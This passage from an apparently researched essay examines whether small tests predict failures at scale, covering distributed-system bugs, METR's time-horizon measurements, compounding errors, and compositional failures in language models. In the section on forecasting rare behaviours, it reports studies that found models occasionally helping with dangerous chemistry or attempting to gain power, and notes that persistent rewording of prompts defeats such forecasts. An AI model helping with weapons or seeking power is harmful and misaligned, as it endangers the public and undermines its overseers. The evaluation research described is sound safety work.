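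Counting nodes also understates the scale needed to reproduce some failures. In another HDFS failure from Yuan's sample, a user deleted a large directory, and the system blocked all writes until the deletion finished. Reproducing it takes one request and very few machines, but the directory has to be large. Only 12 of the 198 failures were severe slowdowns, so the sample gives little evidence of how often such faults need a lot of data.

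### Why wrong answers shrink better than wrong costs

A program's wrong answer usually depends on a particular situation that a few objects can create. The program chooses its next action by checking conditions, such as whether two values are equal or whether a node has a right-hand child. Faulty code runs as soon as an input meets the conditions for it. If a table with a million rows triggers the fault, most of those rows are usually irrelevant, and someone looking for the cause can often delete all but a handful and still get the wrong answer.

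A slow run is usually no longer slow once its input has been reduced, because deleting rows also makes the program faster. If Cassandra's original calculation takes four seconds with 256 nodes, its growth rate implies about a third of a second with 128 and two milliseconds with 32. The calculation is wasteful with 32 nodes too, but nobody would call two milliseconds a failure. Testers can use a specification or a correct program to check an answer at any size, but to judge running time they often have only a time limit, and small jobs finish well within it.

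Marinov and colleagues' experiment had such a limit. To catch altered programs that never finished, they stopped any that took more than ten times the original's time plus one second. The original search tree took about 30 microseconds per test, including the time to check the result. A version 10,000 times slower would have finished in about 0.3 seconds and passed if its answers were right. Their results are therefore good evidence about wrong answers and endless loops, but almost no evidence about slowness.

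Some wrong behaviour also appears only in large cases. The Redis failure occurred because the program mishandled an error that it received only when the number of connections exceeded the operating system's limit. In Kuhn's terms, the failure depends on just one condition, so pairwise testing would find it, but only if someone had included a number that large among the values to test.

Defenders of small tests can answer the Redis case by shrinking the limit along with the job. If a tester lowers the limit to ten connections, the eleventh client should cause the same error. Forcing HBase to split a small table works the same way. To find wasted work, a tester can count operations instead of seconds. The Rust copy of SQLite read all 100 rows of a table to find one, and a count would have exposed that even though the delay was too short to notice. Counting works when the tester knows roughly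 what the count should be and has an input that triggers the waste. Other tools search for the inputs that make a program slowest.

Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues proposed a different remedy: imitating a large cluster on a single machine. Hundreds of nodes on one computer would normally compete for its processor and distort the timing. So their tool first records how long each processor-heavy calculation takes and what it produces. In later runs, each node pauses for the recorded time and then uses the stored result. *ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) used this method to expose known and new bugs in Cassandra and other systems, with up to 512 nodes on a 16-core PC. A developer can run such a test without a cluster, but it still has to include hundreds of nodes.

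## The view that success on long tasks can be predicted from short ones

Some researchers hope to avoid full-size tests by measuring how often an AI system succeeds on short tasks, or on tasks of several lengths, and calculating its chances on longer ones. This works only if the system fails at long tasks for the same reasons it fails at short ones. The simplest version of the calculation began as an argument that AI systems of the current kind could never do long tasks reliably.

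### From compounding errors to compounding gains

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that a language model's answers are less likely to be correct the longer they get. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

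His formula is the same p^n used for repeated risk, with each token as a step. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of ruining the answer, a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being correct. The weak point is the assumption that a wrong token always ruins the answer. Many tokens could be replaced by others without harm, and a model that notices a mistake can go back and correct it. The agents that wrote Claude's C Compiler surely made many mistakes in 100,000 lines of code, but they could find some of them by running tests, and they had time to fix them.

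Sinha and colleagues keep LeCun's assumptions and turn the question round. They ask how long a task can get before a model's success rate drops to some level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length H, in steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with a step accuracy of 0.99 has a horizon of 69 steps, meaning it completes tasks of that length about 50% of the time. Raising the step accuracy to 0.999 lengthens the horizon to 693 steps. For small error rates, the horizon is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

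The step accuracy needed for each doubling shows why short benchmarks can be misleading:

| Horizon at 50% success (steps) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy | 50% | 70.7% | 84.1% | 91.7% | 95.8% | 97.9% | 98.9% |

The first doubling of task length requires a gain of 21 percentage points in step accuracy, and the last requires only one. On a benchmark of single-step questions, a series of models with these accuracies would seem to level off, even though each could do tasks twice as long as the one before. If an AI system's value depends on how long a task it can finish, the benchmark hides most of the progress.

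A test of short tasks may not register improvements in a model that is already highly accurate. On a test of 100 one-step questions, a model with 99% accuracy gets a perfect score 37% of the time, and a model with 99.9% accuracy gets one 90% of the time. An evaluator would need to give each model about a thousand questions to be reasonably sure of telling them apart, although the second can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

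The same sensitivity makes the formula a poor predictor. Suppose a model makes one error in 1,000 questions. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, which corresponds to a horizon of between 124 and 27,000 steps. Doubts about the assumptions of constant step accuracy and no repairs add further uncertainty.

### METR's time horizon

The horizon formula measures a task's length in steps, but most real work doesn't divide into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

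Their first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a financial program run 30 times faster without changing what it does.

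METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. When there was no usable time, the researchers estimated one. Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

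The researchers fit a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. The fitted values of h and β are the ones that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable, with less weight on each task from a large group of similar ones. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

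An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than people. That success rate is an average, and the agent's chance of success varies widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down the results of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Half or more of its failures on these tasks therefore came from tasks it could not do at all, and running them again would not have helped.

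The people whose times were used to measure task length were also new to each task. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Agents succeeded on those repairs about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

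METR also excludes long jobs made up of independent short ones. It counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do it in parallel. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

METR's method relies on extrapolation less than the horizon formula does, because the suite includes long tasks. An estimated two-hour horizon is based partly on the agent's attempts at two-hour tasks. But a single curve has to fit tasks that take seconds and tasks that take a day, so results on the easy tasks can distort the estimate for the hard ones. In a March note, METR (2026) changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell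 from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Occasional careless failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

### Running out of long tasks

The horizons of the leading models have grown exponentially, from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over those years. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger suite of 228 tasks to estimate that the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days, or a little over four months.

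By then the suite was becoming too easy. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When METR analysed Opus 4.6 two months later, the suite had no task longer than 30 hours. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, an evaluator needs enough tasks that the agent fails, but Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

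*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Much of that width comes from the small number of long tasks, since swapping a few of them can change the estimate substantially. METR found that dropping the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the estimate from 12 hours to just over 7. Changing the shape of the curve mattered less. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and as much as doubled their 80% horizons.

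The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that a single person's time on a task is usually within a factor of three of the true length, and a researcher's guess within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably take less time on average than recorded, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. METR's rough correction for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though any reduction from zero to 60% is plausible.

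*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all the models in the same way moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The rate at which horizons grow is therefore better established than the horizon of any particular model.

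METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article about the update, says the new suite of tasks includes some estimated to take people far longer than any in the original. The article cites The Information, a technology news site, for the main results: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

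We can use those figures to test one kind of extrapolation, from past models to future ones. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that if the trend from 2019 to 2025 continued, the best 50% horizon would be a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her own forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and by March she thought even that was much too low. If "about a work week" means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, the old trend was too low by a factor of two within a year.

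Extrapolating to longer tasks has a different weakness, because METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the difficulty of each task length from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator in 2023 who had only tasks of up to half an hour would have seen success hardly fall with length, and might have expected similar success on far longer tasks. Difficulty could flatten again, or rise steeply, beyond the longest tasks in the current suite.

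Predictions based on benchmark tasks also have to hold for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared projected 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model of early September, the projection was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate works out to about 12 minutes.

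The comparison isn't entirely fair to METR. Naam's projections convert scores on a composite index of many benchmarks into METR-style horizons, which adds a second extrapolation to the first. Part of the gap may also come from how each group measures human time. If OpenAI's staff judge a task by how long it would take a colleague who knows the code, one of their hours could equal several of METR's contractor hours. Even so, a 33-fold gap is far larger than any choice of curve would produce. Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, and METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real work.

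### Ord's half-life

Someone handing work to an AI agent will usually want a success rate above 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but they had too few tasks to measure success rates as high as 95%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If the scorer wrongly rejects every answer to 2% of the tasks, no agent can reach 99%.

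The philosopher Toby Ord proposed calculating these horizons instead. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) asks why an agent that can complete an eight-hour task should fail at a 16-hour one, which would seem to be two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord suggests that the agent may have a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not yet failed, it has the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task, measured in human working time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

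This is how radioactive atoms decay, and the 50% time horizon plays the part of the half-life. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The length at which success falls to a rate q is therefore t = T × ln(q)/ln(0.5), where T is the 50% horizon. This is the horizon formula with human time in place of steps. For an 80% success rate the multiplier is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the version of METR's data that Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is about a quarter. Ord considers that close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the data are.

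The table applies the model to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. For comparison, the last column uses METR's curve and sets the 80% horizon at a fifth of the 50% horizon, the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues found.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon (Ord) | Longest task (Ord) | Longest task (METR's curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1/3 | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
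| 90% | 1/7 | 1.8 hours | 56 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1 minute | 14 seconds |

On either curve, an agent that completes half of its 12-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of a few minutes. But the task lengths the curves predict differ by a factor of three at 99% success and more than four at 99.9%, and it is hard to tell from the data which curve is right. Ord judged by eye that his curve, which has one adjustable number instead of two, fits METR's results about as well as METR's own, and he called for a formal test.

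The choice also affects how well the 80% prediction holds for newer models. METR's standard fit gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas Ord predicted a third. When the record was altered to contain no failures on short tasks, the same kind of curve gave an 80% horizon of a little over 2 hours and a 50% horizon of 9 hours, a ratio of about a quarter. A handful of failures on easy tasks can evidently determine whether the half-life model appears to fit.

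Ord's model also gives an estimate of how long 99% reliability will lag behind 50% reliability. If every horizon doubles every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon, because it has to double about six times to catch up. With the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, the delay would be a little under two years. Both estimates assume that the hazard rate is constant and that the doubling continues.

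A constant hazard rate would suggest that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Ord does not treat the fit as proof. Some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and averaging over easy and hard ones changes the shape of the curve even if the rate is constant within each task. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that these differences in difficulty are large.

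### Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

A system can also fail at scale without doing long tasks, because millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test whether a model will do something dangerous, such as helping a user make a chemical weapon, once it has answered far more queries.

By the rule of three, a thousand test queries without a bad answer are consistent with an error rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 bad answers in a million. Jones and colleagues learn more from the same thousand queries by measuring the probability that each one produces a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful answer gives the chance of that exact answer,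 even if it is one in a trillion. For behaviours that can take many forms, the researchers can instead estimate the probability by sampling answers to the same query repeatedly.

Most queries have a negligible elicitation probability, so the danger comes from the few with the highest. A larger set of queries will usually contain one with a higher probability, and Jones and colleagues found that this maximum rises in a regular way as the set grows. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores in the test, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a nearly straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, predicts this pattern for many distributions. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in a million would exceed.

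Suppose, as a made-up example, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−12 and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10^−6. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase will halve it again, so the worst of 10,000 queries will produce the behaviour 0.1% of the time, the worst of 100,000 about 3% of the time, and the worst of a million about 18% of the time. A tester who only read the answers to the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

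In Jones and colleagues' experiments, forecasts of this kind predicted several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by the model to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test had used. The researchers checked the forecasts against queries they had not used to make them, which is better evidence than a good fit to the test data.

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the range of the test and that users' queries resemble the test queries. People trying to extract dangerous information break the second assumption because they keep rewording the queries that nearly worked instead of picking queries at random. New uses break it too. A model tested on chat questions may later run inside an agent with access to files and email, and the original test provides little evidence of what it will do there. The forecasts also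 treat each query as independent of the others, so they can cover a million separate conversations but don't account for an early mistake in one very long conversation affecting everything after it.

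## The view that combining tasks creates failures the parts do not show

The horizon formula and Ord's half-life both assume that a model is as reliable at a step within a long task as at the same step on its own. Some researchers disagree. They think composition (joining tasks or program parts into a larger whole) changes how well a model does each part, so no number of tests on separate parts can predict how the whole will turn out.

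The claim that combining tasks creates new failures is stronger than the claim that errors accumulate. Suppose a model answers each of ten questions correctly 99% of the time when asked them separately. If errors merely accumulate, it will answer all ten correctly about 90% of the time (0.99^10). But if putting the questions together lowers its accuracy on each one to 92%, the chance of ten correct answers is only 43%, and the separate tests would not have revealed the drop. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to score each part inside the whole, without penalising it for mistakes inherited from earlier parts.

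### Two-step questions and long multiplication

To name the capital of the country where *Hamlet* takes place, a model has to combine two facts: the play is set in Denmark, and Denmark's capital is Copenhagen. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named the failure to combine facts in this way the compositionality gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a model shows the gap when it answers both single-step questions correctly but gets the two-step question wrong. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three small models on 20 such two-step questions. The models knew nearly all the single facts but answered only 11 to 14 of the combined questions correctly, depending on the model and the wording. When they failed, they typically gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" instead of "Copenhagen".

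Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, invented symbols for simple operations, such as replacing words with their opposites or swapping two words, and asked older open models to apply two operations at once. Giving the models more examples of the single operations usually made them worse at combining them, because they became more likely to carry out only one of the two.

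Some of the gap between single-fact and combined questions comes from unreliable knowledge of the facts themselves. A model that gets a simple question right once may get it wrong when the wording changes. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore counted only questions whose facts the model gave correctly in every wording, which removed 15% to 44% of the cases that earlier methods would have included. Three models that knew the facts about equally well failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that combined two facts. Each figure is rough because it rests on about 20 questions, but the differences are too large for knowledge to explain. Letting the models write out their reasoning cut failures to between a fifth and a third of their previous level. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that the gap persists in larger models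 and recent frontier models when they have to combine facts without writing out the steps.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied longer chains of steps in *Faith and Fate*. GPT-4 gave the right product for only 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers. The researchers had models write out their intermediate results and sorted the mistakes into two main types: local errors, which are wrong calculations from correct inputs, and propagation errors, which are correct calculations from wrong inputs. The share of correct results fell from almost all in the early steps to almost none in the late ones, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. They concluded that the models could do single steps, perhaps from memory, but could not combine them.

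The paper's evidence doesn't clearly separate accumulated errors from a failure of composition. Accumulation predicts propagation errors, since one early mistake spoils every later step that depends on it. The paper's mathematical argument also describes accumulation, because it assumes a fixed error rate per step. The better evidence for a failure of composition is that GPT-3, after training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones.

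Newer models can multiply longer numbers before they start to fail. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but frontier models still can't solve five-digit ones unless they can write out the steps.

### The running-sum experiment

A model can fail a long task because it lacks some knowledge, because it chooses a bad plan, or because it makes a mistake while carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only the last can happen, because the model is given both the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge is a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. The plan comes from the user, who names one word in each turn, and the model replies with only the running total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64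 and "cable" −32, the correct replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, and they were also nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Yet without thinking, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. By the horizon formula, a model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs. The models did better when the user supplied the numbers directly and they only had to keep a total, but their accuracy still declined slowly. They struggled mainly with keeping track of the total, especially while doing something else.

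Step accuracy fell as the runs went on, and inherited errors cannot explain the decline. A step counted as correct if the new total equalled the model's previous total plus the value of the word, even if the previous total was wrong. An early mistake therefore did not make later steps count as wrong, so step accuracy should have stayed level if errors merely accumulated.

Sinha and colleagues considered two causes. One was the length of the conversation, since models tend to do worse with more text in front of them. The other was what they call self-conditioning, in which a model that can see its own past mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones. The conversation and the number of mistakes normally grow together, so the researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves. They filled them with answers in the model's own format, made a chosen share of those answers wrong, and measured the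 model's accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy was lower than at turn 1 even after 99 correct answers, length caused the drop. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rose had to come from the errors, because the conversation was equally long in every version.

Both causes mattered. Larger models were less affected by length, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. But planted errors lowered the accuracy of these models too. The researchers suggest this is because a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a list of wrong answers with another wrong answer.

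Irrelevant text in a model's context, like errors there, can disrupt a step the model otherwise does perfectly. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, a list of 400 records to process one at a time. Among other small tasks, the model had to write down how many records it had processed so far. The count was never wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. By the rule of three, the error rate should be below 0.04% per step if the steps are independent. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The chance of a first error was about 0.7% per step, nearly 20 times that limit. The model's work on the current record was hardly affected.

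### What thinking models changed

Thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer, did not show self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' test. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts afresh each time. The models didn't refer to their earlier totals in their reasoning, which suggests they added up all the words from the beginning.

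Planted errors still made the ordinary Gemma3 models worse even when the models were asked to reason step by step. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped. That works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs, but many tasks depend on details from much earlier turns.

Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. When the user named many words at once, the non-thinking models that had to answer directly, including some of the largest, could not reach 80% accuracy with more than six words. With thinking, GPT-5 reached that accuracy with 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet with 432.

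Later studies show that thinking does not always protect a model from earlier mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it. On ten hard problems from a mathematics competition, a single wrong solution cut the success rate of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 fell from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. In a follow-up test, telling the open models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect on most tasks. In a number puzzle, the models' new attempts were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made without seeing it.

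The two results are compatible. A model keeping a running sum can ignore its old totals and recompute the sum from the words. But a wrong solution to the problem a model is solving suggests a method, and the model may follow part of that method even after rejecting the answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that even randomly chosen wrong answers lower accuracy, but that training models on prompts with planted errors makes them much more resistant to such errors.

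The evidence is harder to interpret when researchers don't plant the errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that reasoning models make far fewer mistakes than ordinary ones but are also less likely to be right after earlier mistakes. The early mistakes may not cause the later ones, though, since a difficult problem could cause both. Sinha and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they read annotated failures of AI agents. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household chores. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It may have been copying its own mistakes or simply had no better idea.

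### Ten solved questions in one prompt

In the running sum, each answer builds on the last. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested whether even unrelated tasks interfere with each other, using seven open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For each model, they selected questions it had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked each one alone. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions, unchanged, into a single prompt and marked each answer separately. They measured baseline accuracy by asking the questions singly again in fresh runs, so that lucky successes during selection would not inflate it.

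On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, every model's accuracy per question fell when several questions shared a prompt. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points with ten questions, and most of the open models lost more. No answer depended on another, so accuracy per question would have stayed the same if errors had merely accumulated. The models had not reached their length limits, since most responses used less than a quarter of the text the model could handle.

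The explanation that Li and colleagues propose is that the models reasoned less about each question. They labelled the questions and told the models to name the label whenever they turned to a question, which let the researchers count how much reasoning each one received. Compared with the same question on its own, the share was roughly

k^m

where k is the number of questions in the prompt and m is a negative number fitted to each model and dataset. The median value of m was −0.54. With ten questions, each therefore receives 10^(−0.54), or about 29%, of the reasoning it would get alone. The total amount of reasoning grows only 2.9 times for ten times as many questions.

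The table works out the formula for the median exponent and for two of the models, using each model's own median across datasets.

| Reasoning per question, compared with the question alone | 3 questions | 6 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B (exponent −0.15) | 85% | 76% | 71% | 64% |
| All open models (exponent −0.54) | 55% | 38% | 29% | 20% |
| R1 Llama 8B (exponent −0.68) | 47% | 30% | 21% | 13% |

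The researchers didn't measure Claude Opus 5's reasoning in this way, but they found that its total output per question, including the answer, fell by 18% when a prompt contained six questions. If the same formula applies, the exponent is about −0.11, smaller than the median for any of the open models.

The model shortens its reasoning by roughly the same proportion on every question, which leaves too little for some of them. In a made-up example, a model asked one question at a time uses 1,000 tokens on an easy question that needs 200, and 8,000 on a hard one that needs 5,000. With ten questions in the prompt, it uses about 290 and 2,300. That is still enough for the easy question but less than half of what the hard one needs. Li and colleagues call questions that fail in this way fragile, and found that they were mostly the ones on which the model reasons longest when asked them alone.

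To test whether less reasoning could cause such failures, Li and colleagues gave the models one question at a time and cut off the reasoning at the length that question had received in a group. Accuracy again fell most on the questions that normally took the most reasoning. It fell further than it had in the groups, presumably because stopping a model in the middle of its reasoning does more damage than letting it plan a shorter argument. So a shortage of reasoning is enough to produce this pattern, but the researchers don't know why models reason less when questions share a prompt.

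Two of the eight question sets showed no drop. One asked for simple facts, such as the capital of a country, and the other asked yes-or-no questions that need only a little common sense. Combining these questions even raised most models' accuracy, perhaps because models tend to overthink them when asked one at a time. The loss can also be small on harder material. When the researchers used nearly all of GPQA-Diamond instead of selected questions, and put six in each prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, from 89.5% to 88.7%. This may be partly because the groups had six questions instead of ten. The average also hides some of the damage, because the model can correctly answer some questions in a group that it sometimes gets wrong alone, which offsets some of the new errors.

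Sorting the questions removed most of the loss. Random groups of six lowered the eight models' accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by an average of 10.5 points. When Li and colleagues put robust questions into large groups and fragile ones into small groups or alone, average accuracy returned to the level for single questions, and the models still used a third fewer tokens.

### What tests of the parts can still reveal

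These experiments show that accuracy on separate parts is not enough to predict accuracy on the whole. They don't show that tests of the parts are useless, or that only a full-length test is adequate.

The results on fragile questions illustrate both points. To sort the questions, Li and colleagues first had to run them in groups and see which ones failed. They couldn't reuse one model's results for another, because the fragile questions mostly differed between models (the average correlation was 0.24). Predicting fragility from a question's wording worked fairly well for the open models, but for Claude Opus 5 it lowered accuracy by 2 points and saved almost no tokens.

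But a test of separate parts can record, without extra runs, how long a model reasons on each question, and that length is a warning sign. It helps distinguish easy questions from fragile ones that look the same when only right and wrong answers are logged. A few tests with three and six questions could then show how fast the reasoning shrinks, and a curve fitted to the results would give an estimate for ten or twenty. For a single model, questions that failed in groups of one size tended to fail in groups of other sizes too, with a correlation of 0.81, so moderately sized groups are informative about larger ones.

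An evaluator can also test a late step without running all the steps before it. Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy at turn 100 by writing the first 99 turns themselves, so the model had to produce only one reply instead of a hundred. But it is hard to know what to write in those turns, and an evaluator who plants too many errors, or the wrong kind, will measure a problem the model would never have had in a real run.

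Much less is known about long tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before. The running sum has this structure, but its steps are trivial, and Li and colleagues' questions are independent of one another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, set out to study tasks with intermediate results. However, a model can solve the second mathematics problem in each of their pairs without the first, so the results provide little evidence about dependent steps.

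Their mathematical analysis is more relevant. It describes a system that checks the result of each step and retries until one passes. Allowing more attempts makes the system less likely to get stuck, but doesn't reduce the proportion of accepted results that are wrong. If any wrong result ruins the task, a system that has to complete 100 steps with 95% reliability can accept a wrong result at most about once in 2,000 steps (1 − 0.95^(1/100), or 0.05%). The guarantee holds only if the error rate stays below that limit at every step, whatever correct work came before it. Measuring the error rate on isolated steps would not show that it does if the model or the checker does worse in the middle of a long task.

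## The view that small checks can guarantee a large result

For some calculations, a check that takes little compute can keep accepted errors below one in 2,000 at every step of a long task, because the chance that a wrong result will pass has a proven limit. Most of these checks come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes.

These small checks run on the large result itself, so people who use them don't have to assume that small inputs resemble large ones. The checks are small only in that they take far less work than producing the result did, or read only a little of it.

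### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. To find the number in row i and column j of the product AB, a computer multiplies each entry in row i of A by the corresponding entry in column j of B and adds the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, computing all of AB this way takes n^3 multiplications, or a trillion when n is 10,000. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, notes that the fastest known method takes fewer but is too complicated to be practical.

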